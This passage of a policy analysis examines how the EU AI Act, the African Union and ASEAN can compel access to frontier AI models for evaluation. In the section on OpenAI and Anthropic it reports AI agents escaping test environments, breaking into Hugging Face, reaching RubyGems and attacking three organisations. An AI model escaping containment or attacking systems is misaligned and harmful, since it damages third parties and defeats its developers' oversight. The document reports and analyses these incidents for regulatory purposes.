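The Mythos case shows that an EU body can negotiate access to a very sensitive model, but that the negotiation can take long enough for the developer to produce a newer one. It provides much less evidence about the AI Act, because the Commission could not demand access to any model until 2 August, two months after Anthropic's offer. ENISA is also a separate agency from the AI Office, and the Act gives it no authority to demand access to a general-purpose model.

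The purpose of the access was also different. Anthropic limited ENISA to defensive use, such as looking for weaknesses that Europe's software makers should fix. Under Article 92, the Commission would evaluate whether Anthropic was meeting its legal duties or whether Mythos posed a systemic risk. ENISA could find hundreds of software flaws with Mythos without learning how easily a determined user could get past the model's safeguards. The Commission had not used its power to obtain access under Article 92. The Next Web nevertheless presented the handover as an early example of the AI Act at work, and wrongly cited Article 55, which contains the duties of providers, as the source of regulators' access.

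The powers might still have influenced Anthropic before they took effect. Anthropic knew that from August the Commission would be able to demand access to a model and fine the company for refusing, and the Commission had said that it would seek access if necessary. A developer in that position has a good reason to offer something earlier, to a friendlier agency and on its own terms.

However, OpenAI faced the same law and the same date and offered access without months of talks, so the law cannot explain why the two companies behaved so differently. The start of enforcement did not bring a quick settlement either, since the Commission's confirmation came more than five weeks later. Anthropic also had other reasons to agree. Members of the European Parliament were criticising it in public, and it was expanding Project Glasswing anyway, with NATO among the new participants. The Commission has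 not said whether pressure produced the agreement.

Minutes of the meetings would help settle this, especially if they showed that either side had brought up Article 92. Successive drafts of the access terms would also help. If Anthropic had dropped conditions in July or August after insisting on them in June, the powers would be a plausible cause. Researchers could also compare ENISA with similar agencies in countries that have no power to compel access. If those agencies got the same version at about the same time on similar terms, the Act probably contributed little.

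So far, ENISA's lack of access to Mythos 5.1 is slight evidence against the view that the EU's powers changed Anthropic's conduct. The next few models will provide better evidence, because the powers are now in force from the start of each negotiation.

Even after 2 August, Anthropic might have contested a formal demand for Mythos 5. The Act applies to models on the EU market, and Anthropic could have argued that a model available only to approved US organisations was not on that market. The Commission's best reply would have been that Europeans could already use the same underlying model under the name Fable 5. That seems a good argument, but the Commission has not had to make it.

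### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. This date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers in the EU. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* is consistent with this, reporting on 26 August that the Commission had used its powers for the first time that week. Some other outlets give the dates of later official statements about the requests. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026) gives 29 August, when Virkkunen confirmed them, and The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) gives 1 September, when the Commission spoke about them publicly.

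Reports also differ on which companies received which questions. Borak (2026) wrote that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received questions about safety, security and training. Virkkunen told Euractiv that there were two separate sets of requests. The larger set, about copyright, went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions. The safety questions went to some developers of the most advanced models. Virkkunen said the Commission had left out others because it was already in close dialogue with them. Probably far fewer than 30 companies, therefore, had to explain their safety practices.

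The safety questions covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring. On security, the Commission asked how developers prevent people or AI from stealing a model, including by physically protecting their infrastructure. It also asked whether models run in environments they cannot escape, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. On evaluation, it asked how much access developers give outside testers and what they do with the testers' recommendations. On monitoring, it asked how developers track the use of a model after release.

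The questions about outside testers could be particularly useful to the AI Office. For example, if several developers already let outsiders test a version of their model without safeguards, a developer that refuses the Commission the same access will find it harder to call the demand excessive.

The letters were titled "Simple request for information". According to Euractiv, if a company does not reply, the Commission can send another request, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that one too. A developer could probably gain some time by not replying, but this would also give the Commission an easy first case. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, who called the requests "a necessary first step" that would not be enough to enforce the Act.

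The AI Office also needs staff to read the answers it receives. It began enforcement with a team of 36, according to The Next Web. It has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing and evaluation.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Commission officials said on 31 July that they were in talks with both companies, Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the AI Act, was unhappy about how Brussels had found out about the Hugging Face breach. "We learned of it from a corporate blog", Benifei told The Next Web.

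Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) dates the requests to October and says the Commission wanted more detail on the breaches and on whether they had affected any organisation based in the EU.

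This is a gain over voluntary disclosure. In the spring, Anthropic could decide what to tell the Commission and when. By October, either company risked a fine for an incomplete or misleading answer. But the Commission can ask only about incidents it has some reason to suspect. When Virkkunen met the scientific panel in October, its experts raised the concern that many incidents may go unreported, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report. One such incident had already occurred in May, when OpenAI's models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a repository of Ruby software. The Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file the report that the AI Act required.

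### Does the Act cover a model in testing?

Whether the Commission can go further against the two companies depends on an exemption. Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model similarly excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before then. The legal analysis published by Huxiu concludes from the definitions that the duties to document a model, test it and report serious incidents may not apply until the developer places it on the market.

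Several lawyers think the incidents fall outside the Act because they happened during tests. Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". Scannell thinks its drafters never envisaged agents escaping from tests, and that it would be "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape as putting an agent into service. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, was more cautious. Gori told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment a product reaches the market, and that there is no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply before then.

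A Commission official told Euronews anonymously that the Commission will not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and "has an impact on the EU market". The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates globally, and the incident also affected customers in the EU.

The comparison fits the Act's text poorly. The Act defines placing a model on the market as first supplying it there for distribution or use in the course of business. A developer whose model breaks into someone else's servers has not supplied it to anyone. Article 2(8) makes an exception for testing "in real world conditions", which the Act still covers. But the Act defines that as temporarily testing an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, which seems to describe a planned trial rather than an accident.

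The Commission's other answer, given to Tech Policy Press, is that the duties on systemic risk cover a model's entire life, "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". If OpenAI sells a model in Europe today, the Commission can reasonably ask whether OpenAI assessed the risks properly during training. The argument is weaker for a model that OpenAI never meant to release. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) cites OpenAI's own technical report, which found that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face breach. Tech Policy Press reported that the agent ran on two OpenAI models, so the Commission may have a better case on the other model.

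The Act may also cover models used only inside a company. The law firm Weil advises that such a model is generally out of scope, but only if the company can offer its products and services without it and it does not affect individuals' rights. Leading developers increasingly use internal models to help build commercial ones, which makes the first condition doubtful. A break-in that exposed personal data would make the second doubtful too. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, sets out four readings of Article 2(1) under which the Act would cover internally deployed models, and argues for a narrow reading of a separate exemption for scientific research.

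The Commission could also focus on the company's general practices. Stanciuc reported that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Both companies have signed the Code of Practice, which commits them to reassess risks after serious incidents and to report cyber incidents. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that regulators check whether the companies are keeping those commitments.

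Scannell has the stronger argument about a purely internal test, judging by the Act's wording alone. The Commission's case is much stronger if it rests on the developer's duties for the models the developer sells, rather than on the escape itself. The RubyGems incident suggests that the Commission already reads the Act broadly, since OpenAI could only have failed to file a required report if the Act applied to an incident during testing.

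Lawyers anticipated this problem. More than a year before enforcement began, Bertuzzi (2025), in *Applicability of EU’s AI rulebook raises string of thorny questions*, listed how far the Act applies to development and how broad the research exemption is among the open issues. Only the EU courts can settle these issues, and a company would probably have to challenge a Commission decision first.

By early December 2026, the Commission had made no access decision against OpenAI or Anthropic and had not restricted or fined either company. A spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations into both companies, which could open that month or in January. The spokesperson's statement did not cover other developers. There was no public sign of any such measure against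 them, although an access decision might not become public at once.

### What the US could cut off

The order of 12 June showed that a developer's home state, the state whose law governs the developer and its exports, can prevent an evaluation. The home state could do so even if the Commission won the argument about testing and ordered Anthropic to open its next model.

If the US government had issued the same order after the Commission adopted an access decision, Anthropic could not have obeyed both. The Commission could have threatened a fine, but paying it would not have given the evaluators a model to test. Blocking the model would not have helped either, because Anthropic had already switched it off in Europe. The Commission also could not have sent its staff to San Francisco to run the tests, because the order covered foreign nationals inside the United States too. Anthropic could have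 challenged any fine by arguing that it was not at fault, since the US government had left it no lawful way to comply.

The Commission and ENISA are working on a plan for structured access to advanced models, which includes a secure testing platform due by the end of 2026. If evaluators held a copy of a model's weights on that platform, nobody in the United States could switch the model off remotely. But American export controls can also cover what happens to a model abroad. Lutnick's letter lifted the licence requirement for "reexport, or in-country transfer" as well as for export, so a future order could presumably forbid the evaluators from passing the weights on. Anthropic would also have to be willing, and legally able, to send them the weights.

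A block of 18 days might only delay an evaluation, but a longer one could last until the findings were no longer useful, and the Commission has no say over its length. The Commission faces this problem with every American developer, including the two whose replies it was assessing in December. Mistral's home country is France, where EU law also applies, and the US government has much less control over whether evaluators get access to it.

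## What can the African Union require?

On paper, the African Union (AU) can bind a member against its will. Its Assembly, made up of the members' heads of state and government, decides by consensus or, if that fails, by a two-thirds majority of the members eligible to vote. If all 55 members were eligible, 37 governments could adopt a rule on AI testing that the other 18 opposed. The AU's *Rules of Procedure of the Assembly and the Executive Council* require a secret ballot for such a vote, so a government could support the rule without antagonizing AI companies whose investment it wants.

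An evaluator relying on that rule would still struggle to gain access to even one model, partly because of how the AU's rules are worded and partly because the AU has not built what is needed to support them.

### Binding decisions and who they bind

Rule 33 lists the forms that Assembly decisions can take. Regulations apply in all member states, which must take the measures needed to implement them. Directives bind member states to an objective and let national authorities choose the form and means. Recommendations, declarations, resolutions and opinions are not binding. Under Rule 34, regulations and directives become "automatically enforceable" thirty days after publication in the Union's Official Journal, unless the decision sets another date.

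This closely resembles Article 288 of the EU's treaty, but an EU regulation is directly applicable, while the AU's version leaves implementation to the states. Rule 34 lists member states, the AU's organs and the regional economic communities (smaller groupings of African states) as bound by these decisions, but not companies.

Rule 33 allows the Assembly to address a directive to "undertakings", a term EU law also uses for businesses. An evaluator could argue that this word creates a duty on AI developers. A developer would reply that the next sentence of the rule binds only member states, and would probably win.

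These rule numbers come from the text that applied before February 2021, when the Assembly adopted a revised version through the African Union's *Decision on the Draft Rules of Procedures of the Assembly*. Rule 13 in the revised version covers a mid-year coordination meeting that previously had no rule of its own, so the number of each later rule has probably gone up by one. The African Union's *Decisions* (2024), from a meeting of foreign ministers in Accra, are consistent with this, since they cite Rule 36 for sanctions on members that have not paid their dues. The older text covered these sanctions in Rule 35. Anyone drafting an AI regulation would need to use the revised wording as well as the new numbers.

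Articles 7 and 23 of the Constitutive Act, the Union's founding treaty, provide for the two-thirds majority and the sanctions. The Act has no equivalent of the EU's Article 288, however. The list of binding forms is in procedural rules that the Assembly wrote for itself and no national parliament has ratified, so it has a weaker legal basis. This gives a reluctant national judge a reason not to apply an AU regulation.

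### How often the Assembly uses these forms

The Assembly seems to issue regulations and directives rarely, if ever. The title page of the African Union's *Decisions, Declarations and Resolutions* (2026) lists 41 decisions, ten declarations and two resolutions from the February session, but nothing labelled a regulation or directive.

The title alone does not settle the matter, since "decision" is the general term and a document with that title could contain a binding rule. But the verbs also suggest that the decisions do not bind member states. In the July 2024 decisions, the ministers repeatedly "direct" the AU Commission, the Union's secretariat, to act, but they "request", "urge" or "call upon" member states. The Assembly used similar language in February 2026 when it called upon members to make a "big push" against malaria.

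The AU's digital policy is also mostly non-binding. The Bennett School (2025), a public policy school at Cambridge, examined 99 AU documents and found mostly broad digital policies and communiqués, "signalling non-binding mandates". It also counted a handful of directives, though these may be ordinary instructions rather than directives in the sense of Rule 33.

### Sanctions

Article 23(2) of the Constitutive Act allows the Union to sanction any member that fails to comply with its decisions and policies. Sanctions can be political or economic, and can include cutting the member's transport and communications links with other members. Under Rule 36, the Executive Council, which consists mainly of foreign ministers, recommends sanctions. The Assembly must then approve them and set a deadline for compliance, and the accused state may present its case.

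The AU does punish members, mostly over money. It is easy to establish whether a state has paid. In July 2024 the Executive Council sanctioned 22 states, 40% of the membership, for falling behind on their contributions. Eighteen received the mildest kind of sanction, called "cautionary". The Assembly had delegated the power to impose these sanctions to the Council in 2021.

Sanctions for ignoring a policy are much harder to obtain. The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights has described the procedure for imposing them as "deliberative and political". Rule 36 also exempts a state that has "good and reasonable cause" for not complying. A government that could not make an American developer open its model would have a fairly strong case for this exemption. Even if the Assembly rejected that case, the sanctions would apply to the government, not the developer.

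### Is the African Union supranational?

Scholars disagree about how far the AU has moved beyond an ordinary intergovernmental organisation. Olufemi Amao argues in *African Union Law* (2018) that the Union's treaties, institutions and decisions are producing a legal order of its own kind, with some supranational features. Babatunde Fagbayibo is more sceptical, arguing that member states have not transferred the powers a supranational body would need.

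Besides the voting rules, Amao's side can cite the Assembly's power to intervene in a member state, without that state's consent, over war crimes, genocide or crimes against humanity. No EU institution has such a power. If supranational means being able to override a government, the AU is remarkably supranational under its founding texts.

But that power operates between states, and the sceptics have a stronger case on power over companies. The AU Commission is a secretariat and cannot fine anyone. The Pan-African Parliament does not pass laws that companies must obey. A 2014 protocol would give it a larger role, but ten years later the Executive Council was still encouraging member states to sign and ratify it.

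The EU had a similar gap between text and practice before *Van Gend en Loos*. Legal orders can develop faster than their founders intended, which is a reason to take seriously the word "emergence" in the subtitle of Amao's book. But the AU has had no comparable ruling on Assembly decisions, and it lacks the court that would have to give one.

### What is missing between the Assembly and a developer

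Suppose the Assembly adopted a regulation next year requiring developers to give an AU evaluator access to their most capable models, and a company in Lagos refused.

The evaluator would first need a rule that Nigerian courts apply. Section 12 of Nigeria's constitution gives a treaty the force of law only to the extent that the National Assembly has enacted it. An AU regulation is not even a treaty, so a judge would almost certainly require a Nigerian statute. The evaluator might have a better chance in Kenya, where the constitution makes ratified treaties part of Kenyan law, but it would still have to persuade a court that a regulation adopted under a treaty has the same status as the treaty.

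If the developer were in San Francisco rather than Lagos, Nigeria would also need a law that covered foreign companies selling to Nigerians, and a way to make those companies pay.

The regulation would also need an agency to enforce it, and the AU has no body with that authority over AI companies. It could create the organisation itself. The Assembly adopted the statute of an Africa Food Safety Agency in February 2025, in the African Union's *Decision on the Adoption of Draft Legal Instruments* (2025). But such a statute does not necessarily give an agency power over businesses. The treaty establishing the African Medicines Agency needed national ratification.

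Funding would also be a problem. The Assembly may adopt a decision only after the Commission has set out what it will cost, and the Executive Council cited "severe austerity measures" when it capped members' contributions to the 2025 budget at $200 million. International partners were to provide 58% of the total budget of $608 million. An AU evaluator would therefore probably depend on outside donors, possibly including the home states of the developers it tested. This dependence need not corrupt its findings, but it would be a good reason to fund the evaluator several years in advance, so that no donor could quickly punish an unwelcome result.

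A developer that lost its case would also need somewhere to appeal. The Assembly's rules mention a Court of Justice of the Union, which has never sat, and leave the interpretation of the Constitutive Act to the Assembly until that court exists. The African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights operates in Arusha, and the Executive Council elected three of its judges in July 2024. But this court hears human rights cases against states and could not enforce an access order against a company.

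The lack of a court should worry the evaluator's supporters as much as the developers. Demanding a company's model weights is a serious intrusion, and governments will struggle to justify that power if no independent body can check how the evaluator uses it.

Some smaller African organisations, including OHADA and the West African monetary union, have got further with binding law in their own fields.

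### The Continental AI Strategy

The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) is soft law, which encourages member states to act but does not bind them. Its fifteen action areas range from farming and schools to safety standards. Its "Call for Action" asks members to develop national AI strategies and "innovative and agile regulatory instruments" for the safety and security of advanced systems. In the foreword, Amani Abou-Zeid, then the AU's commissioner for infrastructure and energy, urged countries to speed up the strategy's "domestication". Because the strategy is not a treaty, a country that domesticates it is choosing to adopt a policy.

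The decision behind the strategy has even less legal force than its title suggests. In it, the Executive Council "endorses" the strategy and asks member states to "support the implementation", although according to the strategy's acknowledgements, the Council "adopted" it in July 2024. In the same decision, the Council endorsed a model policy on volunteering as a reference guide for members, and Egypt's bid to host the 2027 African Games.

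The ministers also stressed that the decision should have no "financial, legal and structural implications" for the Union. That wording does not rule out duties for member states, but nothing else in the decision creates any. They recalled a moratorium on creating new bodies and offices, which is awkward for a strategy that proposes several. The moratorium is evidently not absolute, since the Assembly approved the food safety agency the following year.

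Outside commentators read the strategy the same way. Enwereazu (2025) contrasts the non-binding strategy with the EU's AI Act. In *The African Union's Continental AI Strategy*, Akana and King'ori expect the strategy to be a "guiding light" for countries writing their own rules.

One of the bodies the strategy proposes, an independent AI Ethics Board, comes close to being a regional evaluator. It would review applications from research groups that want to develop "novel, large-scale AI systems" that could significantly affect African societies. Read literally, the proposal puts this review before development, which is earlier than anything the EU's AI Act requires for general-purpose models. But research groups don't have to apply, and there is no penalty for going ahead after a refusal. The developers most likely to build such systems work outside Africa and have the least reason to apply.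 The board would probably review mainly African university teams and start-ups that wanted its approval for funding or reputation, and not the models that affect Africans most.

Other proposals depend on national governments, and these seem more useful. The strategy proposes that the AU draft model AI laws for members to adapt and help them set up independent institutions to enforce standards and give people redress. It also calls for contests and red-teaming, in which people try to make a system fail, and for public registers of AI systems in use and any incidents. If a dozen countries adopted a model law with a clause on access for evaluators, they would achieve much of what an AU regulation is meant to achieve. The strategy does not include such a clause, and it mentions the EU's AI Act only as one of several foreign examples to consider.

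### AI decisions in 2025 and 2026

No known AU decision on AI since then has given an evaluator power over a company. *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), an entry in the OECD's policy navigator, lists the strategy's implementation period as 2025 to 2030.

In February 2026 the Assembly appointed Abiy Ahmed, the prime minister of Ethiopia, as its Champion for Artificial Intelligence and Digital Health, according to Africa CDC, the Union's public health agency. A champion can raise money and pressure other leaders, but has no legal authority over them. Horn Review's *Artificial Intelligence, Data Sovereignty and the African Union* asked whether the AU has the institutions to turn the appointment into binding and enforceable policy, and the AU does not yet have them for AI testing.

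The Peace and Security Council, a body of 15 elected member states that handles conflicts, adopted a communiqué on AI governance, peace and security on 16 April. Digital Policy Alert's *African Union adopted Communique on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) files it under "Design and testing standards", which sounds relevant to evaluators. The Council's decisions carry more weight than the Executive Council's endorsement of a strategy, because member states agreed in the Council's founding protocol to accept and implement them. ThePerace and Security Council could plausibly press members to test AI that their armies use. However, its mandate is peace and security, and its decisions are addressed to states, so it is poorly placed to get the models that companies sell to the public tested.

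The AU has more influence in international negotiations, where it does not need to command anyone. *Towards a Fourth Digital Empire?* (Spiniello, 2026) presents the strategy as a way for African states to agree on priorities before such negotiations reach their final stages. A common position from 55 governments could matter if a future treaty covered access to AI models, but it would not help an evaluator that wanted to test a model now.

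### The treaty route and the Malabo Convention

A treaty would avoid the doubts about the Assembly's binding forms, because each state that ratifies it clearly accepts its obligations. The closest existing model is the African Union Convention on Cyber Security and Personal Data Protection, known as the Malabo Convention, which the Assembly adopted in June 2014.

The convention needed fifteen ratifications to take effect. Mauritania provided the fifteenth in May 2023, and the convention entered into force the following month, nine years after its adoption. At the same pace, an AI treaty adopted in 2027 would take effect in 2036.

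Other AU treaties have taken longer. A 2003 protocol amending the Constitutive Act needed ratification by two-thirds of members, and 30 had ratified it by December 2020, according to the African Union Commission's handbook (2021). It was still seven ratifications short after more than seventeen years. In July 2024 the Executive Council expressed concern about slow ratification of the treaties for the Union's planned financial institutions.

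African governments can ratify a treaty quickly when they want to. The agreement creating the African Continental Free Trade Area, which needed 22 ratifications, took effect in May 2019, about fourteen months after its adoption. Governments expected to gain from trade, and each had reason to avoid being left out. Supporters of an AI evaluator would need to offer a similar incentive, such as test results that only parties to the evaluator's treaty receive.

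When the Malabo Convention took effect, it bound 15 of the African Union's 55 members. Nigeria, South Africa, Kenya and Egypt, four of the Union's most important technology markets, were not among them, so a developer could have done business in all four without the convention applying to that business.

The convention requires each country it binds to set up an independent data protection authority that can audit the processing of personal data and fine those responsible. In urgent cases where processing violates fundamental rights, the authority can stop it after hearing from those responsible.

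An AU evaluator could help national data protection authorities. For example, it could test whether a chatbot reveals the medical details of people in its training data and send the results to the authority in Senegal or Ghana. That authority could investigate under its national law and perhaps order the developer to stop processing the data. For privacy harms, the evaluator would then have a partner with something like the power to block.

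The same authority could do much less with a finding that a model helps novices write malware, because the convention's data protection chapter would give it no grounds to act unless personal data were involved. This part of the treaty would be of little use to evaluators concerned with the most dangerous capabilities.

Article 29 comes closer to what they need. Most of it concerns computer crime, but it also commits parties to adopt regulations that make vendors of information and communication technology have independent experts assess their products for vulnerabilities and safety. The regulations must also make vendors tell consumers about any vulnerabilities found and the recommended fixes. If a country adopted such regulations and applied them to AI models, an AU evaluator could offer to be the independent expert.

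The AU would still be working largely on the vendor's terms. The article does not specify what access the expert must get, so the vendor could offer an API and refuse the weights. It also does not let the AU choose the expert, and a vendor with a choice might prefer a more lenient one. National regulations could fix both problems, but the convention does not require them to.

No regional authority can step in if a country does nothing. The AU Commission's role under the convention is mainly to promote it, advise governments and report on progress. Parties are to settle disputes by negotiation or, if that fails, by mediation or other peaceful means they agree on. If a developer turned an evaluator away, the evaluator would therefore have to rely on diplomacy.

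Newer trade rules may also affect access. In February 2025, the Assembly adopted annexes to the free trade area's protocol on digital trade. One of them deals with the public-interest reasons for which a state may require the disclosure of source code. Governments that want AI models tested should ensure that safety evaluation counts as one of those reasons. Otherwise, a developer in one African country might be able to use the protocol to resist another country's demand for its code.

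## What can ASEAN require?

ASEAN can bind its members only with their agreement, and it cannot bind AI companies. The African Union's rules let a two-thirds majority outvote a reluctant government, whereas each of ASEAN's eleven members can refuse. The *Charter of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations* (2007), the treaty that sets out ASEAN's institutions, defines it as "an inter-governmental organisation" and lists non-interference in members' internal affairs among its principles.

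### How an ASEAN decision takes effect

Article 20 of the ASEAN Charter makes "consultation and consensus" the basic principle of decision-making, so one government could block a regional rule on access to AI models.

Under the same article, if the members can't reach consensus, the Summit, made up of their heads of state or government, may decide how to make a specific decision. In theory the leaders could agree to put AI testing to a vote. But the Charter gives the Summit no voting rule of its own, so they would probably need consensus to do this. Article 20 also lets other ASEAN treaties set their own decision-making methods. An AI treaty could include majority voting if its parties accepted this when they joined.

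The legal effect of a Summit decision is less clear than that of an EU regulation. The Charter doesn't list which forms of decision are binding, and no article turns the leaders' decisions into law inside the member states. Article 5 obliges members to take "all necessary measures", including passing domestic legislation, to implement the Charter and comply with "all obligations of membership". Whether a decision on AI testing created such an obligation would depend on its wording and on whether the leaders meant to bind themselves, and they usually don't intend a declaration to be binding.

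Suppose ASEAN's members adopted a binding decision requiring each of them to make developers open their models to a regional evaluator. Malaysia, for example, would have a duty to pass a law. Until its parliament did so, a developer in Kuala Lumpur could refuse the evaluator access without breaking Malaysian law.

If Malaysia never passed the law, ASEAN could do little about it. The Secretary-General monitors how members implement ASEAN agreements and reports to the Summit every year, but cannot fine a government or order it to act. Serious breaches of the Charter and cases of non-compliance go to the Summit "for decision", as do disputes that members fail to resolve by other means. If a government ignores the outcome of a dispute procedure, a member harmed by this may also take the matter to the Summit.

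The Charter lists no sanctions that the leaders could impose. It also does not exclude the accused government from the decision, so Malaysia could probably block any measure against itself. The African Union does list sanctions for members that ignore its policies, although it mostly punishes unpaid dues.

ASEAN also has no court that a developer or an evaluator could turn to. Article 25 of the ASEAN Charter provides for arbitration and other procedures for ASEAN treaties that don't set their own, but these are for disputes between states. If a member wants to know what the Charter means, it asks the ASEAN Secretariat, the association's administrative staff in Jakarta.

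*Van Gend en Loos* changed European law only because a Dutch tribunal could send its question to a common court, and ASEAN has no such court for a judge in Manila or Bangkok to ask. Even a clearly worded ASEAN rule on model access would bind companies only as far as each country's constitution and legislation allowed.

### The AI guides

ASEAN's guides on AI have less legal force than anything else it has adopted on the subject. ASEAN adopted the first, the ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics, in February 2024. Its Secretary-General, Kao Kim Hourn, described the guide as "a baseline standard to guide proper AI governance in the region" (Kao, 2025, *SG Dr Kao Remarks for Opening Ceremony of ASEAN AI Malaysia Summit*).

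"Standard" can mean a legal minimum, but here it means advice, because the Guide is soft law.

In January 2025, ASEAN's digital ministers approved a Responsible AI Roadmap and an expanded guide that covers generative AI. Kao said these documents gave member states "practical tools to implement responsible AI practices". Governments can decide whether to use them.

A regulator or ministry can still give a guide legal force in its own country. For example, a health ministry buying a chatbot to advise patients could write parts of the Guide into the contract, along with a right to test the chatbot. The contract and the national law behind it would then bind the supplier. ASEAN could not enforce those terms or require other members to adopt them.

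### The AI Safety Network

The ASEAN AI Safety Network (ASEAN AI Safe) is the closest thing the region has to an evaluator of its own. The leaders announced it in a declaration at their Kuala Lumpur summit on 26 October 2025. The declaration opens with members reaffirming their "shared interest" in AI's potential and in mitigating its risks (ASEAN, 2025). It carries more political weight than a guide approved by digital ministers, but is no more binding. The Network is to operate on a "voluntary and non-binding basis", according to CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*. Digital Policy Alert's *ASEAN Member States adopted Declaration on Establishment of ASEAN AI Safety Network* also describes it as voluntary.

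The Network's job is to share knowledge, coordinate research and bring different disciplines together. It will also help develop national and regional safeguards and support two existing groups of officials, the Digital Senior Officials' Meeting and the Working Group on AI Governance. The US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Expected to Launch in 2026* (2025) also lists training and cooperation with industry and foreign partners among the Network's tasks.

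The Network could test models under these functions. If the members wanted it to check whether a popular model gives dangerous medical advice in Khmer or Tagalog, they could reasonably call that research or support for safeguards. But none of the functions gives the Network a right to access any model, or requires national regulators to consult it, wait for its results or explain any disagreement with them.

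The Network would have to ask developers for access, much as a university laboratory does. Developers might be more willing to agree to the Network's requests because it has government backing and they want good relations with those governments, but they could still refuse. Singapore's existing access also depends on voluntary agreements with developers.

The members' digital ministers endorsed the declaration in Hanoi in January 2026. Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, announced that the Network's secretariat would be in Kuala Lumpur, according to Bernama's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Secretariat To Be Based In Kuala Lumpur* (2026). He described the Network as a "regional platform" for cooperation on training, regulatory preparedness and safeguards. The endorsement confirmed political support for the Network, which remained a voluntary body.

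ASEAN's *Ha Noi Digital Declaration* (2026), the ministers' own statement from the same round of meetings, takes a similar approach to AI. It calls AI a "key enabler of digital future" and commits the ministers to a new Digital Masterplan, which is meant to guide national digital strategies until 2030. The plan could make the members' policies more alike without obliging developers to do anything.

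Much was still undecided after Hanoi. The leaders had told ministers to work out how the Network would operate and how to fund it sustainably, and had asked Malaysia for a formal proposal. Gobind had announced where the office would be, but Bernama reported no budget, staff numbers or start date. In December 2025 the US-ASEAN Business Council had expected a launch in 2026. By early December 2026 there was no clear public sign that the Network had begun work or tested a model.

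In the first few years, funding could limit the Network more than its lack of legal power. Under the Charter, members pay for the ASEAN Secretariat in equal shares, so Laos owes as much as Singapore. AI testing needs expensive specialists and computing power, and if the Network followed the same rule, its budget would depend on what the poorest members could afford. Malaysia or an outside partner may have to pay for much of the testing, which would expose the Network to the same pressure from funders that an African Union evaluator would face.

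ASEAN's *SG Remarks for WAIC High Level Dialogue on Global AI Governance* (2026) presents the Network as a "crucial step toward institutionalising AI safety, ethics, and governance principles". A permanent office could do more than occasional meetings and guides, since it could keep the same staff, build up test sets in the region's languages and talk to developers continuously. But being permanent would not in itself give the office any authority over the companies it studies.

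### The Digital Economy Framework Agreement

ASEAN's members accept binding obligations when they see enough benefit, especially in trade. They signed the Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA) in Manila on 14 November 2026, after negotiations that began in September 2023. Cepeda (2026), in *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement*, calls it the group's first standalone, legally binding agreement on the digital economy. DEFA sets common rules on subjects including digital trade, cross-border data flows, electronic payments, cybersecurity and AI.

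DEFA enters into force 180 days after signing, which would be 13 May 2027, and replaces ASEAN's 2019 agreement on electronic commerce. Governments must also complete their national approval procedures. Before the signing, a Philippine trade official told BusinessWorld that the Philippines would have to ratify DEFA. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *What ASEAN's New Digital Architecture Means for Canada* anticipated that governments would ratify it within the 180 days.

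That would be much faster than the nine years the African Union's Malabo Convention took to enter into force. It would also be faster than Japan's trade promotion agency expected in November 2025, when it thought DEFA would probably take effect 12 to 18 months after signature (JETRO, *ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement Substantially Concluded*, 2025).

A fast timetable would help an evaluator only if the agreement gave the evaluator something to enforce. When negotiators finished their work, ASEAN (2026) listed AI among the "emerging technologies" that DEFA covers. But JETRO, describing the agreement before its final legal review, found that the AI provisions called for cooperation and created no binding obligations. Unless negotiators strengthened those provisions afterwards, they give an evaluator little to enforce, even though DEFA is a binding treaty.

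This was a missed opportunity for supporters of stronger regional rules. ERIA's *Harnessing AI for ASEAN's Future* had recommended putting AI commitments into DEFA to align members' rules with global standards and balance innovation with accountability.

However, 磯野 (2026) argues in *ASEANデジタル経済枠組み協定（DEFA）の意義*, a policy brief from Japan's Institute of Developing Economies, that judging DEFA by its binding commitments overlooks ASEAN's habit of integrating through practical projects, training and the gradual alignment of national rules. The argument is convincing for electronic trade documents, because exporters and customs offices all gain once their systems work together. It is less convincing for model access, because a developer with something to hide does not gain from cooperating. DEFA might help Singapore and Vietnam agree on how to test a model, but neither country could use a cooperation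 clause to obtain the model.

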